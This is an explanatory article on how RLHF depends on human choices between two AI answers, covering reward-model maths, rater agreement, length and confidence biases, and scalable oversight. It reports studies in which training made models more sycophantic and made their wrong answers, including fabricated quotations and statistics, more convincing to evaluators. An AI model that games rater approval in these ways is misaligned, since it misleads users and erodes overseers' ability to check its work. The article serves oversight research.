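# Hard-to-judge comparisons of AI answers as a test bed for oversight research

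## Choosing the better of two answers, and why AI training depends on it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's choices between its answers. A person reads a prompt and two answers and picks the better one, and training then pushes the model toward the kind of answer people pick. The method is about as good as the choices people make, and they often choose badly when the answers are long, take expert knowledge to judge, or sound more confident than they should. Researchers now use these hard choices in experiments because they are a small, present-day version of the larger problem of supervising AI systems whose work people cannot check.

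Suppose one person in 1,000 has a certain disease. The test for it never misses a case, but it also comes back positive for 5% of healthy people. Someone who has tested positive asks a chatbot how likely they are to be ill. One answer, two sentences long, puts the chance at about 2%, because in a group of 1,000 the one sick person tests positive and so do about 50 healthy people. The other answer is four paragraphs long. It explains false positives correctly, recommends a second test, and firmly concludes that the chance is 95%, on the grounds that the test errs only 5% of the time. The advice is sensible, but the number is almost fifty times too high. The mistake is in a single clause, which confuses the share of healthy people who test negative with the share of people testing positive who are ill.

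A *comparison* is a prompt with two answers, where a judge must say which is better. A *rater* is the person who judges it, usually for pay. A rater with two minutes and no knowledge of statistics may well pick the four-paragraph answer.

### From choices to scores

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, found that people struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores, and that comparisons were almost as useful as scores in synthetic tests. Choosing is also easier for the rater than giving a demonstration. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips one or two seconds long and used about an hour of their choices to train a simulated robot to do a backflip, without anyone having to perform the backflip or write a formula for it.

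Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to language models, with raters choosing the best of four texts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, the version that became the template for chatbots, which was built at OpenAI with about 40 contractors. To save reading time, each contractor ranked four to nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 comparisons, and the dataset covered about 33,000 prompts.

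Even so, people are far too slow to judge every answer a model produces during training. Their choices therefore train a stand-in, the *reward model*: a model that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs one number, the score. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula from 1952. If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is

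$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 0.2 gives 55%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other.

Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices that raters actually made as probable as possible. For each comparison the loss, the quantity that training tries to shrink, is

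$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}),$$

averaged over the dataset. Suppose the reward model already scores the correct answer about the medical test 2 points above the wrong one. If the rater picks the correct answer, the loss is 0.13 and the scores barely move. If the rater picks the wrong one, the loss is 2.13, and the push on the scores is about seven times as strong, in the wrong direction. Nothing in the formula separates a rater who has spotted something from a rater who has missed something.

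The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every answer's score changes no prediction. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, points out that comparisons therefore cannot determine an answer's absolute score. A high score means that raters would pick the answer over the alternatives, which may all be bad.

Christiano and colleagues allowed for some error by assuming a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because people make mistakes at some constant rate, however much better one option is. This accounts for a rater who clicks the wrong button, but not for one who reads both answers and prefers the one that says 95%.

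### From scores to a trained model

The reward model then takes the raters' place. The model in training writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the first model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Ouyang and colleagues ran this step on about 31,000 prompts with no human labels at all. The quantity to maximise is the score minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

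$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}.$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the answer, $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is the model it started from, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is included because the reward model has learned only from the kinds of answers raters saw, so its scores may be unreliable for answers that are very different.

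The method spread because of its results. Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Human choices are still part of training in 2026. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 lists preference data among the material for reinforcement learning, and in the model's system card Anthropic describes hiring workers for "preference selection". Comparisons are only one of several parts of training, and they matter most where a program can't check the result. Where a program can, as with unit tests for code or a proof checker for mathematics, a developer can reward correctness directly.

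### What a wrong choice does

Suppose 69% of raters prefer the 95% answer to the correct one. The reward model fits those choices by scoring the 95% answer 0.8 points higher. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) bases its analysis on the exact solution to the penalised objective, in which training multiplies the starting probability of each answer by $e^{r/\lambda}$ and rescales. If the model starts out equally likely to give either answer and $\lambda$ is 0.2, the odds in favour of the wrong answer become $e^{0.8/0.2}$, or about 55 to 1. The model then gives the wrong answer 98% of the time, although only 69% of raters preferred it. Real training only approximates this solution, and a real model has more than two answers to choose from, but the shift is in the same direction because the raters' error goes into the scores and training rewards the model for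 repeating it.

Shapira and colleagues looked for this effect in *sycophancy*, the tendency of a model to agree with a user's false belief. For each of many prompts containing such a belief, they generated 64 answers that agreed with it and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. Agreement got the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. They then drew several answers from a language model and kept the one with the highest score. Drawing more answers increased sycophancy on the prompts where the reward model scored agreement higher, and reduced it on the rest. Optimisation therefore strengthens whatever preference the scores already reflect, whether for agreement or for correction.

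More worryingly, training can make a model's wrong answers more convincing to the people judging them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people judge a model's answers to questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (a few thousand words), with three minutes per question. The reward model was based on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users choose between the answers of two models. After training, people approved 9.4 percentage points more of the answers, while the share of correct answers hardly changed. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, people accepted 46.7% of its answers before and 70.2% after. On programming problems, with ten minutes each and a reward that imitated the simple tests people tend to write, approval rose by 14.3 points and acceptance of wrong programs by 18.3 points,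 again with little gain in correctness. These were small models even for 2024, the time limits were tight, and people judged one answer at a time instead of a pair. But the models became more misleading under an ordinary training recipe, without anyone intending it.

A milder, early case comes from Ziegler and colleagues, whose summarising models mostly copied whole sentences from the source text. Raters preferred these summaries to ones written by people. One explanation the researchers offer is that some raters checked accuracy by looking for copied text, which is quick to do.

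A similar problem reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. The company began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which can favour agreeable answers. Users in small trials before release had liked the model. OpenAI suspects that several changes combined to cause the problem, so the episode doesn't isolate the effect of the clicks.

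### Why more raters do not solve it

A larger dataset averages out raters' random errors, but not errors that consistently favor the same kind of answer. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that raters' errors are random. A rater may mistake length for helpfulness, or reward confidence when the answer is wrong.

Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, works out the consequences. In Xing's model, the log-odds that a rater picks the better answer are

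$$\ell = \eta + \beta\,\Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference in quality that the rater would see after full deliberation, $\beta$ is the attention the rater actually brings to it, and $\eta$ is a lean that has nothing to do with quality, for instance toward longer answers. Let the correct answer about the medical test be better by $\Delta = 2$. With full attention ($\beta = 1$) and no lean, 88% of raters choose it. With a tenth of the attention, 55% do, which is exactly what a true quality gap of 0.2 would produce under full attention. Now add a lean of 1 toward the long, confident answer. The log-odds fall to −0.8 and only 31% choose correctly, which is where the 69% above can come from.

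Xing calls a comparison "hard because close" when the two answers are about equally good, and "hard because hidden" when one contains a serious error that few people notice. A near-even split does no harm in the first case, since either answer will do. In the second, it trains the reward model to treat the error as nearly irrelevant.

The number of labels needed to tell which answer is better grows with $1/\beta^2$, where $\beta$ measures attention, so a tenth of the attention requires a hundred times as many labels, even with no lean. If the lean is unknown, no number of labels is enough, because many different combinations of quality, attention and lean fit the percentages equally well.

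Uneven attention can produce a wrong ranking even when the majority is right in every comparison. Suppose answer A is better than B, and B is better than C. Raters prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time, and B to C 88% of the time, because C's flaw is easy to see next to B. Bradley-Terry scores fitted to equal numbers of each comparison would rank B first, because its large win over C raises its score by more than its narrow loss to A lowers it. Xing also found inconsistencies in Chatbot Arena votes, beyond sampling noise, that no single set of scores can reproduce. Uneven attention would cause such inconsistencies, but so would differences in voters' tastes.

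### The oversight problem

The medical test example has a right answer, which anyone can find by doing the arithmetic. Leike (2024), who had worked on these methods at OpenAI, describes a harder situation in the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, where someone must choose between two answers without access to the truth. They might have to decide which of two responses is better, or whether anyone came to harm during a long series of actions by an AI agent. Leike said in 2024 that one could still mostly pay people to answer such questions, but that this would eventually stop working. *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, another talk, explains that models take on harder tasks as they improve, while the difficulty of the tasks people can reliably evaluate stays the same. RLHF should start to fail once the models' tasks are too hard for people to evaluate reliably.

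Methods meant to keep working beyond that point are called *scalable oversight*. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines it as "the ability to provide reliable supervision" to models in a way that stays effective once they reach or exceed broadly human-level performance. The supervision can be labels, reward signals or critiques. The definition includes supervising models that know things their supervisors don't and models that deliberately mislead.

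It is better to test methods before such models arrive, because a test needs a *reference label*, a verdict to score against, and today somebody can usually supply one. Wen and colleagues took their reference labels from readers without a time limit and, for programs, from thorough test suites. Leike suggests planting a flaw in an existing answer, so that the altered version is very probably the worse of the two. Bowman and colleagues favour tasks on which experts can still grade what non-experts achieved with a model's help (a design called sandwiching), so that mistakes are found in the experiment and not in the outside world.

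Without the reference labels, the experiment by Wen and colleagues would have looked like a success, because it would have shown only that the model's approval ratings went up after training.

Bowman and colleagues concede that present-day tests have an obvious weakness, since current systems differ in many ways from the future ones the research is about. An error that an expert can find in an afternoon may not resemble one that no expert would ever find. But if a method fails on the first kind, there is little reason to trust it on the second.

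## How often people agree on the better answer

In the best-known studies, two people who judge the same pair of AI answers pick the same one roughly 63 to 77% of the time, compared with 50% if they chose at random. Researchers often use this *agreement rate* to measure how hard a set of comparisons is, because they can compute it without knowing which answers were better. It can mislead, though, because two raters can agree and both be wrong.

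### Figures from the early papers

Ziegler and colleagues had people choose the best of four texts, which were either summaries or continuations of a book excerpt. The continuations were supposed to sound positive. The researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random picks. They agreed with their hired raters 46% of the time on summaries and 38% on continuations. Many of the texts were very similar, so even people who understood the task in the same way and tried to be consistent often disagreed. This made quality control difficult, because a hired rater who disagreed with a researcher might have been careless or might just have had a different opinion.

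Later work mostly used two options. Ouyang and colleagues report that in a 2020 study of summaries by Stiennon and colleagues, researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, give or take 4 points. For InstructGPT, whose prompts covered a much wider range of tasks, the raters who produced the training data agreed 72.6% of the time. A second group, hired from the same vendors but without the first group's screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time, so the screening doesn't explain the agreement.

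*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), from Anthropic, reports the lowest of the two-option figures. Crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with a model and chose between two replies at each turn. The researchers let the crowdworkers decide for themselves what counted as helpful or harmful, and did not select them for agreement. On about 320 comparisons, researchers and crowdworkers agreed about 63% of the time, which Bai and colleagues call poor. The margin of error is about 5 points either way. Bai and colleagues suspected that these comparisons were harder than usual, because their reward models also did worse on them. But the dataset excluded comparisons where the crowdworker expressed only the weakest available preference, which removed many of the closest calls.

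### Correcting for chance

Percentages from tasks with different numbers of options are not directly comparable. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by measuring how far two raters get from chance agreement toward perfect agreement:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e},$$

where $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. If raters choose all the options equally often, $P_e$ is 25% with four options and 50% with two. The last column below makes that assumption, and treats the InstructGPT figures as rates per pair of answers.

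| Task and raters | Options | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations and summaries, researchers with each other (2019) | 4 | 60% | 0.47 |
| Summaries, researchers with hired raters (2019) | 4 | 46% | 0.28 |
| Continuations, researchers with hired raters (2019) | 4 | 38% | 0.17 |
| Summaries, researchers with each other (2020) | 2 | 73% | 0.46 |
| InstructGPT, training raters with each other (2022) | 2 | 72.6% | 0.45 |
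| InstructGPT, second group with each other (2022) | 2 | 77.3% | 0.55 |
| Conversations, researchers with crowdworkers (2022) | 2 | 63% | 0.26 |

The 60% from 2019 and the 73% from 2020 turn out to be almost the same level of agreement.

In practice, $P_e$ comes from how often each rater chose each option, which matters when one option dominates. Suppose two raters agree on 90% of comparisons. If each picks model A half the time, kappa is 0.80. If each picks model A 90% of the time, they would agree on 82% by chance, and kappa drops to 0.44. A low kappa can therefore mean that the raters disagree a lot, or that one model wins nearly every time.

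### From agreement to accuracy

Suppose that every comparison has a right answer and that two raters each find it with probability $p$, independently of each other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate is

$$a = p^2 + (1-p)^2, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad p = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2a - 1}}{2}$$

if the raters do better than chance. Agreement of 73% then implies that each rater is right about 84% of the time, and agreement of 63% implies about 75%. Accuracy comes out higher than agreement because a mistake by either rater is enough to break the agreement.

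The 63% is how often the researchers and crowdworkers agreed, though, and the two groups may not be equally accurate. If the researchers are right with probability $p$ and the crowdworkers with probability $q$, they agree $pq + (1-p)(1-q)$ of the time. If the researchers were right 90% of the time, the crowdworkers would be right only about 66% of the time.

The calculation also gives a rough target for reward models. If raters are right 84% of the time, a reward model that always preferred the right answer would match a single rater's choice 84% of the time, more often than raters match each other. The InstructGPT reward models predicted a rater's choices about as well as another rater would, matching 72.4% of the choices of raters whose data they had trained on and 69.6% of other raters' choices.

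All of this depends on the raters making their mistakes independently, which is doubtful. Some comparisons fool nearly everyone. If the chance of a right choice varies from one comparison to the next, with average $\bar p$, then the agreement rate becomes

$$a = \bar p^2 + (1-\bar p)^2 + 2\,\mathrm{Var}(p).$$

The variance is never negative, so shared difficulty can only raise agreement, and the simple formula then overestimates accuracy. Suppose raters are right 95% of the time on 80 of 100 comparisons and 31% of the time on the other 20, as in the medical test. Their average accuracy is 82%, but they agree 84% of the time, and the simple formula converts that agreement rate into an accuracy of 91%. On the 20 difficult comparisons, two raters still agree 57% of the time, and when they do, they are wrong in five cases out of six.

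Those 20 are *hard comparisons* in the sense relevant to oversight research, because ordinary raters often get them wrong but a better-placed judge can settle them. A dataset with a high agreement rate can still contain many of them. The 84% inferred for the summary study is best read as an upper limit on the raters' average accuracy.

### Close calls, clear preferences and matters of taste

The formula also assumes that there is a right answer. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined individual judgements in two public datasets to see what raters disagreed about. MultiPref has about 10,000 comparisons, each with four judgements on a five-point scale: a clear or slight preference for either answer, or a tie. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored each answer from 1 to 5, and the preference is the difference between two answers' scores.

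Raters disagreed about which answer was better, with at least one of them feeling more than a slight preference, in 39% of MultiPref comparisons and 24% of HelpSteer2 comparisons. They had strong preferences in opposite directions in 11% and 15% of comparisons, respectively. Zhang and colleagues read a sample of the disagreements and concluded that more than three quarters involved things like the answer's length, its technical level or an ambiguous prompt. Errors in an answer played a part in 14% of the sampled MultiPref disagreements and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what people like, and asking how accurate the raters are makes little sense for those comparisons.

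For graded scales like these, researchers use a weighted kappa, which counts a large disagreement as worse than a small one. The quadratic version sets the penalty to the square of the distance between two ratings. On MultiPref's scale, two raters who slightly prefer opposite answers are two steps apart, for a penalty of 4, and two who clearly prefer opposite answers are four steps apart, for a penalty of 16. The weighted kappa is 1 minus the total penalty divided by the penalty expected by chance. It is 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, both low. The difference is hard to interpret because the datasets differ in their prompts, models and raters.

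Expertise is another source of disagreement. Crowdworkers made two of the four judgements on each MultiPref comparison, and screened experts made the other two. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compared the two groups and found large disagreement on individual comparisons, but replacing one group's labels with the other's did not change the overall ranking of the six models. The disagreement matters little for ranking six models, because averaging over thousands of comparisons hides it, but it matters more for training a reward model on the individual labels.

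Reward model scores partly reflect how clear a preference is. Bai and colleagues found that reward models predicted crowdworkers' choices more accurately when the gap between the two answers' scores was larger. For models trained only on helpfulness data, the accuracy closely followed the Bradley-Terry formula. Accuracy fell when both answers had high scores. Good answers are harder to tell apart, and the training data contained fewer of them. But Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models separated the two answers about as decisively when raters were divided as when they agreed, even after training on every individual judgement.

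Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, tried to teach a reward model the difference. Their method puts comparisons in order, from the strongest preference to the weakest, and trains the reward model to give stronger preferences larger score gaps. Take two comparisons. All four raters agreed on the first and three of four on the second. If the reward model's score gaps between the preferred and rejected answers are $s_1$ and $s_2$, the probability it assigns to this order is

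$$\frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1} + e^{s_2} + 1} \times \frac{e^{s_2}}{e^{s_2} + 1}.$$

Training maximizes this probability. The 1 in each denominator represents a dummy comparison with a gap of zero. It always comes last in the order, which pushes both gaps to be positive. With gaps of 2 for the unanimous comparison and 0.5 for the contested one, the probability is 46%. Swapping the gaps lowers it to 14%, but the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss would be the same in both cases. With only one comparison in the list, the method reduces to Bradley-Terry.

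Kaufmann and colleagues tested three measures of preference strength on MultiPref. Agreement among the four raters worked best. It raised the reward model's score on RewardBench 2, a separate test of reward models, by 3.0 percentage points, and matched the ordinary method's final score with about 30% fewer comparisons. The raters' own statements that a preference was clear or slight added only 0.6 points, which could be chance. Response time didn't help, perhaps because raters also had to answer other questions. Agreement among raters seems to be a better guide to how clear a comparison is than a rater's own statement, but it costs more because it requires paying for four judgements instead of one.

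### Judging on someone else's behalf

Agreement may also depend on whose needs the raters have in mind. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people informally try out models on their own tasks, six graduate students compared pairs of answers to programming questions. They took the point of view of a described user, either a novice or an advanced developer, and chose one answer or a tie. On standard benchmark questions, they agreed 94% of the time, with a kappa of 0.80. When the researchers rewrote the questions to include that user's circumstances and wishes, agreement fell to 40%, with a kappa of −0.17.

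The evidence for this large drop is thin. The 40% comes from 24 cases in which two students judged the same item, and the published counts imply that 15 of these came from a single question that all six students saw. The 94% probably overstates agreement, because the researchers had removed very long answers and kept only questions on which at least two AI judges agreed. Itzhak and colleagues call the result for personalised questions inconclusive. The students gave a plausible explanation for the low agreement on these questions. The answers were longer, so they sometimes skimmed, and they found it hard to tell whether an answer met technical wishes they didn't share or fully understand. Paid raters, too, often judge answers to questions that someone else asked.

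### Comparing is hard, but scoring is harder

People tend to agree even less when they score each answer separately instead of comparing two directly. In *Tailoring Vaccine Messaging with Common-Ground Opinions* (2024), crowdworkers agreed 57.3% of the time when they compared two messages, with a tie allowed, and 44.2% of the time when they scored each message separately. One reason is that people use scales differently. When expert judges in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) rated aesthetic quality from 1 to 5, one gave extreme scores 10% of the time and another 81%. The judges' rankings were more alike when they compared pairs.

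Agreement alone can't show which method is more accurate, so researchers need answers whose order of quality they know in advance. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) took 30 tasks of the kind large law firms handle, such as revising an indemnification clause or drafting questions for potential jurors. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write documents for these tasks at three levels: excellent, good and intermediate. They set the levels through instructions about six qualities, including precision, completeness and handling of ambiguity, and kept the differences modest so that the comparisons would not be trivial.

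Fifty-one lawyers with a median of 10 years' experience judged the results. For each task, a lawyer received one document from each level and either compared all three pairs or scored each document against a rubric (a checklist of criteria that legal experts had written for that task). This produced 1,530 comparisons and 1,539 rubric scores.

| | Comparing | Scoring with a rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-level document came out ahead | 66.9% | 54.2% |
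| Rank correlation with the intended order, judgements pooled by task | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Median time per judgement | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

A rank correlation of 1 means that the pooled judgements put the three levels in the intended order, and 0 means no relationship. The gap between the methods is much wider in the second row because pooling amplifies a small advantage. Each task had about 17 comparisons for each pair of levels. If 17 people judge independently and each is right 67% of the time, their majority is right about 93% of the time. The rubric scores were so close to chance that pooling had little to amplify. Two documents from different levels received the same points about three quarters of the time on criteria where they could have differed.

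The lawyers' comparisons also provide a check on the formula for agreement. At an accuracy of 66.9%, the formula predicts that two lawyers will agree 55.7% of the time, and they agreed 55.3% of the time. But this case favoured the formula because the researchers had generated 50 versions of each document, so two lawyers almost never saw the same pair, and a misleading passage in one document could not fool them both.

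The advantage of comparing over scoring may be overstated. The higher-level documents were almost always longer, which may account for much of the lawyers' success, and scoring with a different rubric might have worked better. Lawyers with at least 20 years' experience followed the intended order in only 56% of comparisons, against 74% for those with four to seven years. Either the more experienced lawyers were worse judges or they had a different idea of good legal work from the one in the instructions. Still, comparing worked better than scoring at every level of experience and with all eight AI models tested as judges.

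Few training datasets have 17 judgements to pool. Kaufmann and colleagues note that large-scale RLHF typically shows each comparison to one person. The lawyers' 67% is therefore a better guide than the correlation of 0.908 to the reliability of a single training label.

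## Why people choose the worse answer

A rater who picks the worse of two AI answers usually does so for one of four reasons: the answers are nearly equal, the rater lacks the time or knowledge to find a decisive flaw, a surface feature such as length or confidence misleads the rater, or the criteria leave room for different opinions. Oversight researchers need to tell these apart because only some of these choices are mistakes that a better-placed judge could correct.

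Suppose both answers about the medical test put the chance of illness at 2%, but one explains it slightly better. Some raters will pick the worse explanation, which does little harm. Some training data contains many pairs like this. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) used software to measure how similar in meaning the two answers in each pair were. They found many more very similar pairs in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset from its work on helpful and harmless assistants, than in UltraFeedback, whose answers and labels both come from AI models.

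Suppose one answer says 95%. A rater may miss the mistake because they don't know enough statistics or don't have time to do the arithmetic. People who check code have the same trouble. In a pilot study by Wen and colleagues, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for each program and avoided complicated inputs such as very large numbers, so a program that breaks only on large numbers would pass.

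A rater who could do the arithmetic may still choose the 95% answer, because four orderly, confident paragraphs look like the work of an expert. Lack of time makes this more likely, since people who can't check everything look for something quicker to judge. The graduate students who compared programming answers for Itzhak and colleagues had to assess seven qualities in each pair and compared about 12 pairs an hour. They sometimes skimmed long answers, and several said afterwards that they had relied on rules of thumb.

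Vague criteria also lead raters to disagree. Zhang and colleagues examined the prompt "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (a kind of database). One answer introduced itself as a server, while the other imitated a command prompt and waited for input. Both are reasonable readings of the request. Raters can also disagree because their values differ. When a user asked for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, one model rejected the idea and another suggested some methods.

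A statistician can settle whether the chance is 2% or 95%, and thorough tests can settle whether a program works, but neither helps with two equally good explanations or with the database prompt. Someone could write a rule that favours the command prompt, but an expert enforcing it would not be discovering anything the raters had missed. Only comparisons where an answer has a decisive flaw make good tests of oversight, because they give a method something to help raters find. If a method changed people's choices between two equally good answers, nobody could tell whether it had helped.

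### More raters help only if most of them are right

The usual remedy for unreliable raters is to ask several and take the majority. If each of three raters is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p).$$

With $p = 0.6$, this comes to 64.8%. With $p = 0.4$, it comes to 35.2%, which is worse than asking one person.

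| Chance that each rater is right | Majority of 3 is right | Majority of 11 is right | Majority of 101 is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 64.8% | 75% | 98% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 25% | 2% |

In the first row, the raters' errors are scattered and cancel out as the panel grows. In the second, most people make the same mistake, perhaps because the wrong answer sounds more confident, so a larger panel is more likely to choose the wrong answer. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) classifies the sources of disagreement between raters and makes a similar distinction between random variation and systematic variation, which a model can learn.

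Real datasets probably contain both sorts of comparison. In the earlier example of 100 comparisons, 20 of them hard, a single rater is right 82% of the time overall. A majority of three raises that to 84%, but a majority of 11 lowers it to 82% again, because the panel gets nearly all of the 80 right and only 9% of the 20. The developer has paid for eleven times as many judgements with no gain in accuracy. Two separate panels of 11 would agree with each other 97% of the time, so anyone who used agreement to check the labels would think nearly all of them were correct.

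### How confidence hides errors

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) examined which faults people penalise and which they overlook. The researchers collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, mostly written by AI models. One group of crowdworkers marked specific errors in each text, and another group scored its overall quality from 1 to 5. The researchers then estimated how much each type of error lowered the quality score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, while false statements and misreported details from the request lowered it much less.

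One likely reason is that checking a fact takes effort, whereas anyone can see that a model has refused. The crowdworkers' agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.94 for refusals and 0.64 for factual errors.

People's first impressions of one quality also seem to affect how they judge others. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed crowdworkers a text that a model had written for a different prompt. The crowdworkers rightly marked it as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in it, although their instructions were to judge the facts regardless of the prompt.

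In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues varied how confident the texts sounded by giving the models hidden instructions to respond either authoritatively and persuasively or in a cautious, uncertain way. The researchers checked 300 of the examples themselves to estimate the true error rates. Crowdworkers noticed too few factual errors overall, missing more in confident texts and fewer in cautious ones. They reported more factual errors in the cautious texts than in ordinary ones. The researchers, however, found fewer in the cautious texts, apparently because those texts were shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong.

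The hidden instructions make this better evidence than a simple correlation. Confidence and overall quality scores correlated at 0.68, but that could be because better answers deserve to sound more confident. The main weakness is that the researchers supplied the reference labels themselves, and they acknowledge that the labels are not strictly unbiased.

Hosking and colleagues also cite a 2023 study in which Kabir and colleagues compared ChatGPT's answers to programming questions with human answers. Errors appeared in 52% of ChatGPT's answers, but people preferred ChatGPT's answers 39% of the time, which Kabir and colleagues attribute to their wordy, chatty style. The two percentages don't show how often people chose a wrong answer.

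### Length as a clue to quality

Length is harder to separate from quality. The better legal documents in JudgmentBench were nearly always longer, so Yang and colleagues regenerated the weaker document in each pair to make it the longer one, then asked returning lawyers to judge 300 of these reversed pairs. They assumed that being longer helps the better document as much as being shorter hurts it, and that nothing else about the pair changes. Under these assumptions, about 66% of the better document's advantage over chance was associated with length.

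As a rough calculation, suppose lawyers choose the better document 67% of the time when it is longer, which is 17 points above chance. About 11 of those points are associated with length and 6 with everything else. If the effects simply add up, the 11 points count against the better document when it is shorter, and lawyers choose it only 50 + 6 − 11 = 45% of the time, slightly worse than chance.

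Yang and colleagues avoid calling this a bias. A good legal document covers exceptions and spells out its reasoning, which takes space, so a lawyer who favours the longer document may be using a sensible clue. They do suspect that the lawyers were quick partly because they used shortcuts like this one. But a clue that works well on ordinary documents can fail once training rewards a model for producing it, because the model can make an answer longer without making it better.

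### Disagreement that expertise can't settle

Length is also a matter of taste. Zhang and colleagues sorted disagreements between raters into ten causes. The most common was how much detail people wanted. Raters often favour long answers on average, but individuals frequently disagreed about which length suited a prompt. For example, a question about whether gold or silver makes a better gift drew one answer of 356 words and another of 53. The table shows how often each cause contributed. The columns add up to more than 100% because a disagreement can have several causes.

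| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Which of two refusals is better | 20% | 0% |
| Whether to decline for safety reasons | 16% | 0% |
| Whether to comply or refuse | 5% | 4% |
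| Whether the model can do the task | 4% | 4% |

The sorting itself took judgement. When three of the researchers independently classified 50 disagreements from each dataset, their kappas were just under 0.6.

The table may understate how serious a problem errors are. Zhang and colleagues sampled only comparisons on which raters disagreed, so a flaw that every rater missed could not appear in the sample. Such flaws matter most for oversight, and finding them requires a judge who knows more than the raters.

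Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, tried to separate legitimate judgement calls from choices that are hard to defend. They took 21 principles for chatbots from an earlier project and had GPT-4o decide which of two answers, if either, better followed each one. A pair then falls into one of three groups:

- **Consensus:** at least one principle favours an answer, and none favours the other. In an emergency, "911" beats "You should call the emergency telephone number".
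- **Conflict:** the principles favour different answers. "Take an aspirin" is more directly helpful, but "See a doctor" is better at referring people to experts.
- **Indifference:** no principle favours either answer.

When principles favor different answers, the rater has to decide which principle matters more, but a rater who goes against a consensus among the principles seems to be choosing arbitrarily. Buyl and colleagues applied the method to the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF and to PKU-SafeRLHF, another public safety dataset. Only 15 to 20% of pairs involved a conflict. When the principles agreed, raters chose the other answer 28.9% of the time in HH-RLHF and 14.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF.

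Some of those choices were probably mistakes, but the figures don't measure rater error directly. The raters did not work from these 21 principles, so they may have cared about something that isn't on the list. GPT-4o may also have misjudged some pairs. When GPT-4o chose between the HH-RLHF answers, it went against the consensus less than 1% of the time, compared with 15.6% for DeepSeek-V3, so the consensus partly reflects how GPT-4o judges. Someone with relevant expertise would have to review the contested pairs to find out how many of the human choices were wrong.

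### Does training on human feedback teach models to mislead?

If people overlook errors in polished answers, training a model on their approval could produce more polished errors. Wen and colleagues found this pattern in the experiment described earlier, where training made a model's answers more convincing but hardly more correct. After the training, the share of answers that evaluators misjudged rose from 40.8% to 48.2% on questions about long stories (with the reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes) and from 31.3% to 45.7% on programs.

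The increase came from changes in the answers, not from carelessness. Evaluators used their full three minutes on the story questions both before and after training, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. Before training, an answer might begin by supporting one option and end by supporting the other, which was easy to spot. After training, the answers were consistent, and evaluators found the invented evidence in them more convincing. One answer included a fabricated quotation full of statistics about the economics of academic publishing, and the evaluator cited those statistics as a reason to agree. The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, and some wrong programs passed every test they wrote.
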